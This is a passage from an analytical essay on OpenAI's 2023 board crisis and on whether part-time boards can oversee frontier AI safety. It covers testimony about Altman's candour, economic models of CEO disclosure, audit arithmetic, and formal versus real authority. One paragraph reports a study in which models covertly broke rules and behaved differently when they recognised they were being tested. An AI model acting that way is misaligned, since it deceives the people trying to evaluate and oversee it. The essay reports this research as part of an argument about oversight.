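Zilis, a director at the time, supported under oath Toner's claim that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her testimony that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Her ties to Musk are a reason for caution, but OpenAI has never denied that the board found out this way.

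The sitting directors' answer, that ChatGPT was a research project built on an existing model, explains why nobody thought to tell the board. It is a fair but partial answer, since few people expected the product to take off. Three of the directors also worked at OpenAI and presumably knew about the launch, so only the outside directors were uninformed. Toner's example shows that management could release a product that changed the company without telling the outside directors. It does not show that Altman lied, and Toner didn't claim that it did.

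**The Startup Fund.** Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which *Entrepreneur* described as a $175 million fund for early-stage AI companies. *Entrepreneur* also reported her complaint that his ownership contradicted his claim to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman did own the fund, and OpenAI ended his ownership in 2024. It is less certain that he did not tell the board, because the public evidence for that is Toner's word.

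Altman's claim may also have been literally true. Owning a fund that invests in other companies is different from owning part of OpenAI, and legal ownership need not mean that the owner keeps the profits. Still, because a financial stake barred directors from some votes, the other directors had good reason to want a full account of his business interests. At the trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that when Altman told the Senate he had no equity in OpenAI, he left out an indirect interest he held through another company. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and had withdrawn from decisions where appropriate, but he was talking about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had invested, which does not answer Toner's point about the fund.

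Toner's most direct accusation that Altman lied concerns her board seat. She said he tried to remove her over a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a more specific version, in which directors compared notes on their separate conversations with Altman and concluded that he had given one of them the misleading impression that another wanted Toner to go.

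Sutskever testified that he thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director. He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and had supported her leaving at least once. So there was a legitimate question about her place on the board, and Altman did nothing improper by raising it. Whether Altman lied depends on exactly what he said about a colleague's opinion in a private conversation, and the directors have not published their notes.

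Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, but she gave no details. OpenAI referred PYMNTS to a prepared statement when asked to comment on the podcast. Taylor's public response that week defended Altman's leadership and did not dispute Toner's specific examples.

The GPT-4 Turbo episode is the closest to a detailed case, and it shows how hard these accusations are to verify. Sutskever admitted at his deposition that he had believed Murati's account and had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

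According to Futurism, Murati said under oath that Altman wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip review. This is first-hand evidence that he told her something untrue, but he might have misunderstood Kwon rather than lied. He also said it to an executive, so her account does not by itself show that he misled the directors.

Molo put a stronger version to one of his expert witnesses, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. In Molo's version, Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a sensible opinion about what boards should tolerate, but Schizer assumed that Molo would prove the facts, so his answer is not evidence for them.

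Toner claimed more broadly that no single incident mattered much. She said that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this the directors "just couldn't believe" him. Sutskever's memo opened with a similar charge, that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that he set his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email, and did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make discussions about him "disappear".

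The memo was poorly investigated. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several named colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had, and he had not thought to speak to the people it described. He also wrote that Altman had been "pushed out" of Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he ran before OpenAI, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive. Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, has said that it would be wrong to say it fired Altman. Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that he had learned no facts that changed his view.

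Murati's testimony filled part of this gap. She said Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive with her and others. She also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She probably would not have volunteered that if she were merely settling a score.

At the trial, Molo put it to Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all sworn that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. They are not four independent sources, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and the outside directors relied on what Sutskever and other executives told them. Toner and McCauley also speak from their own experience about what Altman told the board, and McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". But they gave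 few examples, and those that outsiders can check are mostly omissions.

Asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I do not think so," according to DW. He refused to concede that the old board had dismissed him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His explanation is close to WilmerHale's wording and consistent with much of what the witnesses described. A manager who tells two people what each wants to hear can think he is keeping the peace, while both of them can reasonably call it dishonest.

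The old board had the best chance of finding out whether its suspicions were correct. It had access to the people and documents, and it could have asked Altman about each incident and recorded his answers. It gave up that chance by acting without a full inquiry.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against, or missing | Established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a dangerous product caused the dismissal | Early speculation | Toner's denial; her and McCauley's testimony; WilmerHale's finding | No; the evidence points the other way |
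| The old board dismissed Altman because it did not trust him | The board's post of 17 November; WilmerHale; sworn testimony | None of substance | Yes |
| Outside directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT | Toner; Zilis under oath | OpenAI disputes its importance, not the fact | Yes |
| Altman hid his ownership of the Startup Fund | OpenAI removed the ownership in 2024; Toner says he never told the board | No public record of what he disclosed | Ownership yes, concealment not proven |
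| Altman lied to push Toner off the board | Toner; press reports of directors comparing notes | Altman's general denial; no published notes; Sutskever had also backed her removal | No |
| Altman gave Murati false information about a safety review | Murati under oath | Altman denies deceiving her; no public account from Kwon; possible misunderstanding | Probably, but not that he meant to deceive |
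| Altman gave the board false information about safety processes | Toner | No details or documents | No |
| WilmerHale cleared Altman of misleading the board | "Did not mandate removal" | The summary contains no finding on his honesty | No |

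## Can part-time directors learn enough to judge frontier AI safety?

The outside directors on OpenAI's old board complained mainly that they did not know enough about what was happening in the company. If Altman's character was the cause, a more candid chief executive would solve the problem. Economists who study boards have a less personal explanation, that even an ordinary chief executive withholds information because of what directors might do with it. And directors who are told everything may still lack the time or training to understand it.

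### Why chief executives tell watchful boards less

A board advises the chief executive on strategy and monitors him, overruling or dismissing him as a last resort. Both jobs depend on information that comes mostly from him. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models mathematically what happens when the same people do both jobs.

In their model, a company must make a non-routine choice of one project out of many. The chief executive wants a somewhat different project from the one that would earn shareholders the most, and he also enjoys being in charge for its own sake. Often he alone knows which group of projects deserves a close look. The directors have time to investigate only one group, so they learn nothing useful unless he points them to the right one.

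If the CEO tells the directors what he knows, they give better advice. He welcomes this because it makes the company more valuable and leaves the decision with him. But they also become more likely to take the decision away from him. Adams and Ferreira put the probability of that at I × (σ² + g²) if the board knows what he knows, and at I × g² if it doesn't. I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1; g is the gap between the project he wants and the one shareholders want; and σ² is his remaining uncertainty about the best project after hearing the board's advice. Telling the directors therefore raises his risk of losing control by I × σ², an increase proportional to the board's independence.

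Suppose, for illustration, that a chief executive values the board's advice at 5 and would lose 100 if the directors took the decision from him. If sharing information with a friendly board raises that risk by 3 percentage points, his expected loss is 3, so he shares it. If sharing it with a tough board raises the risk by 8 points, his expected loss is 8, which is more than the advice is worth to him, so he keeps quiet.

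In the model, the chief executive won't share what he knows with a board above a certain level of independence. Shareholders may then do best with a "friendly" board, which monitors him less closely but learns more from him. In some cases, though, he would share information even with a fully independent board, and in others shareholders would have to give up so much oversight to get his information that they are better off without it.

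The model looks bad for mission guardians, because boards have them for their independence. In the model, chief executives have a second reason to withhold information from such directors. Directors shade their advice to steer the chief executive towards the project they prefer, and the advice gets vaguer as the two sides' preferences diverge. A board whose aims differ sharply from management's therefore has less useful advice to offer in exchange for information.

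But the result depends on Adams and Ferreira's assumption that directors cannot punish a chief executive for staying silent, because people who spend so little time at a company may not know what he should have told them. That assumption fits safety less well than business strategy. It is plausible for an acquisition nobody has thought of yet, but a board can list in advance the safety matters that the chief executive must report: every public release, every failed test of a specified kind, every decision to skip an internal review. Failing to report a listed item then becomes a ground for dismissal, even if the underlying decision was sound. Such a list would have covered the release of ChatGPT, which the outside directors learned about on Twitter, but it can't cover a danger that nobody on the board has imagined.

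Adams and Ferreira also look at companies that separate advising from monitoring, as in Germany, where a management board runs the business and a separate supervisory board watches it. The chief executive tells his advisers everything, since they can't overrule him. The supervisors can then be fully independent without reducing the advice he gets, but they usually learn only what they find out for themselves. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee on an American board works in a similar way and should therefore be fully independent. The same reasoning could apply to a safety committee, but the separation breaks down if managers also consult the committee's members for advice. For boards that do both jobs, Adams and Ferreira warn that making directors more independent is not enough unless they also get better access to information.

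### Do real boards behave this way?

A theory about what people don't say is hard to test. Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, tried by writing to all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies, of whom 628 replied. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they took less part in board discussions. Directors who often advised the chief executive felt better informed by management, and directors who were friends with the chief executive were more likely to see their role as advisory.

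This fits the theory, but the survey recorded what directors believed, and directors don't know when they have missed something important. On average, the Swedish directors agreed that management told them enough, as many boards presumably would just before a scandal. Causation may also run the other way, with chief executives seeking advice from directors who were already well informed.

Evidence from company results points in the same direction. Adams cites Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, who found that performance worsened when companies added outside directors and information about the business was hard to get. They used stock analysts' forecasts to judge this difficulty. Frontier AI would rank near the difficult end of almost any such measure.

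### When the chief executive can ask a machine

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025, revised August 2026), Ferreira and Li studied how the exchange of information for advice between a chief executive and the board changes once an AI system can advise the chief executive privately at almost no cost.

In the model, a chief executive puts effort into finding a deal and then tries to assess it. Without AI, she manages to assess it half the time. When she fails and knows it, she can ask the board, whose assessment will probably be right. But asking reveals that she couldn't assess the deal herself, and if the board turns out to be tough, it will replace her. She asks only if the bonus she expects from a good assessment is worth the risk to her job. If shareholders want her to ask, they must choose a board that is not too likely to be tough.

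AI gives a chief executive less reason to ask the board for help. As a "coworker", it solves some of the problems she can't, and getting an answer privately carries no risk of dismissal. As a "tool", it makes her better at solving problems herself. She then needs a smaller bonus to make the effort worthwhile, and a smaller bonus gives her less reason to risk her job by going to the board.

In the example Ferreira and Li use for their charts, the board gets 60% of the problems she brings to it right, and the AI system solves 20% of those she can't solve. Their formulas then imply that shareholders should cut the chance of a tough board from 50% to about 28%. If the system also multiplies her own skill by one and a half, the best chance falls to about 23%. They chose these illustrative inputs to make the charts readable, and nobody has estimated the real values.

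In this equilibrium the chief executive still takes her hard problems to the board. But because she could consult the machine instead, shareholders have to make the board friendlier to stop her, which weakens oversight. The coworker effect lowers the company's value overall, while the tool effect raises it despite the weaker oversight.

Several assumptions in Ferreira and Li's model limit what this implies for AI companies. Shareholders in the model pick the board that serves them best, while OpenAI's nonprofit directors picked one another. The hidden information is about the chief executive's competence at judging deals, not about a danger to the public. The model also assumes that directors know more than the AI system, because a chief executive who could get better answers from the AI would never ask the board.

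That assumption is weakest at a company that builds frontier AI, where the chief executive can consult some of the world's best researchers, as well as the company's newest AI systems before customers have them. Outside directors may still be the best people to ask about Congress, a merger or a lawsuit, but they are seldom the best judges of whether a new model's test results are reassuring. If chief executives share information to get advice, they have the least reason to volunteer information about safety.

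AI could also help directors get through long documents and ask better questions. In the model, this makes the board's advice more valuable and lets shareholders choose a tougher board. However, AI would have to improve directors' abilities considerably more than chief executives' to undo the original effect. In a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Ferreira called this unlikely, since chief executives use AI every day and most independent directors serve part-time. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), based on a survey of corporate governance professionals in March and April, describes boards' use of AI as "uneven, and still maturing".

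### What is a clean report worth?

One result in Ferreira and Li's paper seems to count against audits. In their model, the board may discover by itself that the chief executive faces a problem she cannot solve, but this possibility does not make her more forthcoming. When the directors discover the problem, they also help her solve it, so she ends up no worse off than if she had told them. Penalties for concealment would give her a reason to tell them, but Ferreira and Li rule these out on the ground that nobody can specify strategic problems in advance.

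Their finding is about incentives in a company where the chief executive already discloses everything that matters. Where she doesn't, the board's own inspection has a more basic use, because directors can learn things they would otherwise not know. The following example uses illustrative numbers to give a sense of how much that is worth.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a serious safety problem. Management tells the board about 30% of the real problems and never invents one. Managers need not be dishonest about the other 70%, since they may have missed those problems or decided they weren't serious. Out of 1,000 such releases, 100 have a problem, and the board hears about 30 of them. It gets a clean report on the other 970, of which 70 have a problem. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a problem only from 10% to 7.2% (70 in 970), so the directors learn very little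 from it.

An independent audit finds 80% of real problems but also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. Of the same 1,000 releases, it passes 20 that have a problem and 810 that don't, so a clean audit lowers the chance of a problem from 10% to 2.4% (20 in 830). Managers would have to report about 78% of real problems for a clean report from them to be as reassuring.

| What the directors have (illustrative figures) | Chance that a serious problem remains |
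|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Clean report; managers disclose 10% of real problems | 9.1% |
| Clean report; managers disclose 30% | 7.2% |
| Clean report; managers disclose 60% | 4.3% |
| Clean audit that finds 80%, with 10% false alarms | 2.4% |
| Clean report (30%) and clean audit, with unrelated blind spots | 1.7% |
| The same, but the audit finds only 30% of what managers did not disclose | 5.7% |

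The three rows for management's reports show what Adams and Ferreira's friendly board might gain. If a gentler board persuaded managers to disclose 60% of problems where a tougher one got 10%, its directors would cut their remaining uncertainty by about half. A competent audit reduces uncertainty by more than that, and it doesn't require directors to be lenient.

The last row matters most for anyone designing an audit. An auditor who works only from the documents and test results that managers supply will tend to miss whatever the managers missed or left out. Even if the auditor is honest and skilled, a clean audit will then add little to the managers' own clean report.

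Small differences in risk add up when releases are frequent. After ten clean reports from management on ten different models, the chance that at least one model has a serious problem is about 53%. After ten clean audits, it is about 22%. (This treats the models as unrelated, although in practice a company often builds one on another.)

Audits also raise false alarms. In the example, 90 of the audit's 170 alarms are false, so when it raises an alarm, the chance that the model has a problem is only 47%. Compared with relying on management alone, adding the audit catches 56 more problems in 1,000 releases, assuming the blind spots are unrelated, but causes 90 needless delays. If a delay is long enough to fix the problem, the audit is worthwhile whenever a serious problem would do more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a needless delay.

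For a harm like a large cyberattack, that test is easy to pass if the directors count everyone's losses, but much harder if they count only the company's. This is because the company bears all of the loss when a competitor gets ahead, while strangers may bear most of the harm from an attack. A board that served only investors could therefore decline to commission the audit without miscalculating.

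The example leaves out the hardest step by assuming that everyone can recognise a "serious problem" and that the directors know how often the auditor is right.

### Meetings, hours and the limits of attention

Even if managers hide nothing, directors may be unable to cope with the information they receive. In *Are Boards Designed to Fail?*, Boivie, Bednar and colleagues (2016) reviewed research from finance, psychology, sociology and management and concluded that boards in most large corporations probably could not monitor managers continuously, even if the directors were qualified and motivated.

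*Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (FM magazine, 2016), written by three of the reviewers, describes ten barriers identified from almost 300 research articles. Directors have demanding jobs elsewhere, often in industries that taught them little about the company's own. The board may be too large for its members to know one another, it meets rarely and follows a fixed agenda, and its members feel that they should defer to the chief executive. A powerful chief executive also influences the agenda and the choice of new directors. The remaining barriers are the company's size and complexity.

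Their example was the conglomerate General Electric, which in 2015 had $117 billion in revenue, more than 300,000 employees, and businesses ranging from aviation to water treatment. Its part-time directors attended 13 board meetings that year. The reviewers thought some firms might be "too big to monitor", a phrase quoted in Conversable Economist's *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016). Ruth Aguilera, one of the reviewers, says in Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?* that "we do not believe boards are naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent".

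General Electric is not much like a frontier AI company. OpenAI had about 770 employees and one main line of business in November 2023, so size and sprawl cannot explain why its outside directors were uninformed. The more likely causes on the review's list are deference, the chief executive's power, and the directors' dependence on him for information. This diagnosis is more hopeful than "too big to monitor", because a company can change its procedures more easily than its size. But AI companies have been growing quickly, and their technology is hard to understand even when they are small.

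More recent figures suggest that ordinary boards have changed little. Jones (2025) reports in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* that most large American public companies have eight to 12 directors and three or four committees. In the Private Directors Association's *Private Company Governance in 2026*, directors of private companies reported attending roughly seven to nine meetings a year. According to *Public Company Director Pay Rises 3% as Board Expectations Expand* (2026), from the American directors' association NACD, the typical public company director has served 6.1 years, down from 8.7 in 2015. The chief executive also chairs the board at 35% of the companies, which gives them a great deal of influence over what directors discuss.

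A fairly diligent director might give a company 250 hours a year, or about six working weeks, including work outside meetings. That time has to cover finance, hiring, lawsuits, deals and executive pay as well as safety. The public safety report on a new frontier model can run to well over a hundred pages, and a director needs perhaps ten hours to read one, question the staff and follow up. Six releases a year would take about a quarter of the director's time. This is possible, but it leaves almost no time to check whether the reports are right.

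In their review, Boivie and his co-authors think that boards can do well as advisers and in short bursts, when directors set other work aside to replace a chief executive or judge an acquisition. The release of a major new model looks like that kind of event. A board could prepare for it, clear a week, and bring in help. This works for one or two releases a year, but doing it every six weeks would amount to the continuous monitoring that the reviewers thought boards could not do.

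### Does expertise help?

Companies and regulators have mostly tried to improve boards by making them more independent. Velikonja, in *The Political Economy of Board Independence*, calls the evidence that this improves performance or reduces wrongdoing "at best, inconclusive". She suspects large investors like the reform because it replaces more meaningful ones.

The case for expertise is stronger when it is the right kind. Adams and Ferreira cite a study by DeFond, Hann and Hu of how share prices reacted when companies appointed financial experts to their audit committees. Prices rose when the appointee was an accounting expert, but not when the appointee had another financial background, such as general management, even though both qualified as experts under American rules. Share prices reflect only what investors expected, and the researchers did not check whether the accountants caught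 more errors. Still, the finding fits the view of Boivie and his co-authors that a director's knowledge helps most when it matches what the company is going through.

The same distinction applies to AI boards, where having run a software company is closer to general management than to accounting.

Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) argue that an effective monitor needs independence, expertise in the relevant area, enough time, and motivation, all in the same person. They argue that dividing these qualities among directors does little good, because an expert who is too busy or too close to management won't raise the alarm, and the others won't know that they should. Boards need at least one director with all four qualities for each major area, but not every director has to have them.

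This standard is demanding, and probably nobody on OpenAI's 2023 board met it for technical safety. Sutskever understood the models better than any other director but was not independent, because he was an employee. Toner was independent and studied AI policy, but she depended on others for information about the company's systems.

### What makes frontier AI harder

Other boards also oversee products that most directors don't understand, such as drugs, reactors and aircraft. Those boards can usually draw on retired specialists and settled test methods, and their products usually change slowly. Frontier AI has fewer retired specialists, less settled test methods and products that change faster.

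The shortage of independent people who understand the largest models is hard to fix. A former employee may still own shares in the company or a rival, and a professor may depend on a company for funding, computers or jobs for students. Suitable people do exist, such as Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. But each board needs several of them to avoid relying on one person's judgement about safety, and those it appoints can no longer audit the company independently.

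Test results for AI models are also more open to dispute than crash test results, partly because models can behave differently when tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from the testing group Apollo Research and from OpenAI, trained models not to break rules covertly. In their tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking for one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, and that this recognition itself lowered the rate.

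A director reading that result would need to know enough to ask how much of the drop would persist in ordinary use, a question the researchers themselves could not answer precisely. A summary slide with the two percentages on it would be accurate but would give most boards the wrong impression.

Directors also have less time to judge each model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 in April, and GPT-5 in August. A board that met eight times a year would have had about one regular meeting per model. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both accounts could be true, and directors would need someone to tell them whether the faster tests were as good.

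Directors have to find out who inside the company disagrees, how strongly, and what evidence would change the decision, but they don't have to repeat the tests or settle scientific disputes. A well-prepared outsider can learn this if the dissenters can reach the board and somebody has told the director where the disagreement is.

### Remedies and what they cost

In *Board 3.0* (2019), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon propose a third kind of board. The first kind mainly advised the chief executive. In the second, today's kind, independent part-time directors monitor the chief executive, but Gilson and Gordon think these directors know too little, have too few resources and care too little about the result. They would add a few directors like those that private equity firms place in the companies they own. These directors would spend far more time on the company, have their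 own analysts, and be free to challenge management's strategy in detail.

The time and the analysts would help directors oversee safety by making them less dependent on what the chief executive chose to share, so Adams and Ferreira's trade-off would matter less. But private equity directors work hard because they have a lot of money in the company, and Gilson and Gordon would pay their new directors largely in long-term shares. At a frontier AI company, this would give the best-informed directors the strongest financial reason to release the product.

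A company could instead pay directors a good salary, but it would then have to find another reason for them to care, and would probably have to choose people who already do. Directors who work closely with managers for years may also come to think like them, or become a second management team, which slows decisions and makes it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed internal auditors for frontier AI companies in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Banks and many other large companies already employ internal auditors to check whether the company's controls work and to report directly to the board. Because these auditors don't build the product or manage its risks, they can judge the people who do. At an AI company, they might check whether a model went through the required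 review, whether staff acted on warnings, and whether the summary given to the board matched the test results.

Schuett adds that whistleblowers could take their concerns to the internal auditors. This could have helped in 2023, when OpenAI's outside directors learned of the executives' complaints partly through Sutskever's memo, which relied on one colleague's screenshots. An audit team could have collected the same complaints as they arose and asked Kwon what he had actually said about GPT-4 Turbo.

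Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it. Capture is the most serious of these drawbacks, because internal auditors draw their salaries from the company and may hope for another job there. Much therefore depends on whether the board alone can hire, pay and dismiss them. Even if it can, auditors know the company from the inside and can share its assumptions, as with the audit in the last row of the table. Checking whether staff followed procedures also reveals little about whether the procedures were any good. Schuett presents internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be sufficient, and it would be a mistake to expect more of it.

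A cheaper option is to give the board's safety committee a few technical staff of its own and a budget for outside advisers. The staff could read the full test results, talk to engineers without a manager in the room, and tell directors which two or three questions matter. This separates monitoring from advice, much as Adams and Ferreira's supervisory board does. It also suits the pace of releases, because full-time staff can follow a model for months before directors need to decide.

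The committee would have to compete for these people with companies that pay some of the highest salaries in any industry. It might offer them less money and no shares, and their colleagues might regard them as inspectors. Outside advisers avoid some of these difficulties, but they start out knowing less, need the company's permission to use its unreleased models, and in many cases hope to sell it their services again. These problems apply to outside auditors too, unless the law gives them a right of access.

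Boivie and his co-authors suggest putting more insiders on boards, since employees know what is going on. OpenAI had insiders on its board, with mixed results. They did not make sure that the outside directors heard about ChatGPT, but one of them, Sutskever, eventually gave the outside directors their most detailed information. Employees on a board keep it better informed only when they are willing to contradict the chief executive they work for.

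A board could adopt all of these remedies and still find its own staff calling a model unsafe while the company's researchers, who know it better, call it safe. Directors without the training to settle the disagreement themselves must choose whom to believe, and it helps to agree on a rule before there is a launch date. They might agree to delay a release until the staff withdraw their objection or an outside tester overrules it. In the illustrative example, that rule would cause many needless delays, and the directors would have to defend each one to a chief executive who was often right that the model was safe.

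## Can a board refuse when investors, staff and the chief executive want to go ahead?

A board with good information and able staff can still fail to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal right to dismiss their chief executive, but he was back in the job five days later.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain how someone can hold the right to decide (formal authority) without controlling what happens (real authority). In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one project from many. Some would be disastrous, so neither will choose blindly, and each tries to find out which are good. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts because it will probably suit her better than doing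 nothing.

The subordinate therefore gets his way whenever he knows enough to decide and his superior doesn't, even though she holds all the formal authority. If she knows enough with probability E and he does with probability e, this happens with probability (1 − E) × e. If E is 20% and e is 90%, she makes 20% of the decisions herself and approves his choice in 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough to act.

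Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates gain real authority when the boss has too much to do and when decisions are urgent. Outside directors of an AI company usually face both conditions. The model fits OpenAI before the dismissal, when managers released ChatGPT without the outside directors knowing.

It fits the dismissal less well. The directors made their own decision rather than approving a manager's proposal out of ignorance. They then lost control of what followed because OpenAI's staff could take the project to another company, which the subordinate in the basic model can't do.

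### What each side could threaten

The board had legal control of OpenAI's contracts, code and name, and it could hire and fire. But it could not keep researchers from resigning, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could threaten | What the threat would cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Legal control of the company | To keep Altman out even if the company collapsed | The nonprofit's influence over the technology |
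| Microsoft | Computing power, money and jobs | To hire the staff, or to stop supplying OpenAI | A very large wage bill and damage to its own investment |
| Staff | The knowledge needed to build the models | To leave together | Their OpenAI shares |
| Thrive Capital and other investors | Cash for the employees' shares | To call off the purchase | Little |
| Altman | The loyalty of staff and investors | To start again elsewhere | Little, once Microsoft had offered him a job |

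*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, explains why the staff and Microsoft had so much power. Much of Microsoft's investment reportedly came as cloud computing credit, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. After Altman's dismissal, Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its commitment to OpenAI while pressing for his return.

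Startups pay their staff partly in shares because they have little cash. When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors were arranging to buy some of the employees' shares. Some of these investors then began to pull out and considered valuing the company at zero. The sale to Thrive went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. (The chapter calls this a rise of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.) The board's decision put at risk the most money many employees had ever been close to receiving.

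The chapter calls such people "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and the company cannot work without them. The chapter suggests that the AI companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable". OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders, who could not elect directors, but left it exposed to employees and a supplier who did not need formal power to put pressure on it.

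Microsoft's offer mattered because it removed the risk of leaving. An employee who quit without it would have given up colleagues and computing power, with no guarantee that anyone else would follow. The offer let the whole group move together and continue its work. Signing the staff letter also became more attractive as more people signed, since nobody wanted to stay at a company everyone else had left. Even an employee with no strong opinion of Altman had good reason to sign, so the enormous majority who did is weak evidence of what the staff thought of him.

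According to Fan and Nguyen, the staff also asked in the letter for new lead independent directors and named two, Bret Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd. Two days later, Taylor was the designated chair of the new board. He may have been an excellent choice, but the people he was supposed to oversee had asked for him.

By that Tuesday the directors could no longer have what they wanted, a working OpenAI without Altman. If they held out, most of the researchers would probably continue the same work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to its shareholders. The director who said that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission may have been right about the law, but the nonprofit would have lost the company it controlled while the technology survived under an owner with no such mission. The other side could see this too, so the board's threat to hold out was weak.

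The directors did win some concessions by bargaining. Altman came back without a board seat, one of the directors stayed on the board, and there was to be an outside review.

### Would a fuller explanation have changed the result?

An explanation from the directors would probably not have moved the investors, who wanted to keep the team together whoever was in the right. But it might have weakened the staff's ultimatum, which worked because nearly all of them signed it. The directors would have needed only enough researchers to hesitate, perhaps a quarter or a third, for OpenAI's survival without Altman to look plausible.

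The board's best chance to persuade employees to stay was between Friday afternoon and Sunday night, before Microsoft's offer, when leaving was still risky. Each employee's choice depended partly on what they expected colleagues to do, and in that situation a small early change of opinion can spread.

The directors would have struggled to justify their decision publicly. Many employees would have dismissed the complaints about ChatGPT's launch and the Startup Fund as procedural. The more serious complaints came from senior leaders and rested largely on Murati's screenshots. Publishing them would have exposed her on the day she became interim chief executive and needed the goodwill of Altman's supporters. Because the directors had not asked Altman or Kwon about the incidents, either man could have disputed the account within hours.

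To issue a detailed statement, the board would therefore have needed to hold the inquiry it skipped and find a successor who would stay whatever happened. It could also have waited until employees had sold their shares and had less to lose. But the directors had reasons to hurry. Sutskever feared that Altman would thwart them if he heard of the plan, and the attempt would have failed if one director had changed their mind.

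Given the evidence the board had on 17 November, explaining its decision more fully would probably have got it better terms when it lost, and would have had a modest chance of preventing the loss. Months of preparation would have helped more, but would have risked Altman finding out.

### How a mission wears away

The reversal took five days, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats it as part of a slower process. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" to describe how public companies abandon social commitments that most of their shareholders support.

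Suppose a bidder wants to buy a clean company and raise its profits by polluting. He offers one small shareholder $1,000 more than her shares are worth. She would give up $1,500 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. But her shares have, say, one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome, so she feels responsible for only about 15 cents' worth of harm, and she sells. The other shareholders reason the same way. Directors who want to stay in charge expect this, so they start polluting before a bidder appears.

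OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when the chapter came out, so they had no scattered shareholders for a bidder to tempt. In the chapter's version of the theory, staff and suppliers with shares take the bidder's place by pushing for the more profitable and riskier course, and no group of equal strength opposes them. According to the chapter, turning OpenAI into a public benefit corporation probably would not have prevented this.

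The chapter presents its account of OpenAI as speculation, and the evidence that staff acted because of their shares is circumstantial. Their letter accused the board of undermining the mission. Employees without shares might have signed it too, since they also want a stable employer, and a board that dismisses a popular chief executive without giving reasons makes a company look unstable. Share ownership probably explains the everyday pressure to release products better than it explains the staff's response during the five-day crisis.

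If shares are the problem, a company could, for example, grant more of them at the end of three years if it has met its safety goals, and fewer if it hasn't. But someone has to decide whether the goals were met. A study by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett, cited in the chapter, found that executives whose pay is tied to environmental and social targets nearly always hit them. Three years is also too short if the danger takes ten to appear, and few researchers would accept a job that made them wait ten years for that pay.

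A company could also borrow money on unusual terms and pay staff in cash. Legal scholars have designed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either would make neglecting the mission expensive for existing shareholders. But lenders would be hard to find, because few people will accept poor returns for a good cause. OpenAI left its capped-profit structure because even capped returns did not attract enough money.

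The chapter concludes that if the public believes AI is seriously dangerous, it should not leave the solution to private arrangements of this kind.

### The Ben & Jerry's case

Fried and Reiter approach the subject from the investors' side. They worry mainly that mission guardians will do too much, and they call the conflict between guardians and investors potentially unmanageable. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss, and they thank Larry Summers for commenting on the paper.

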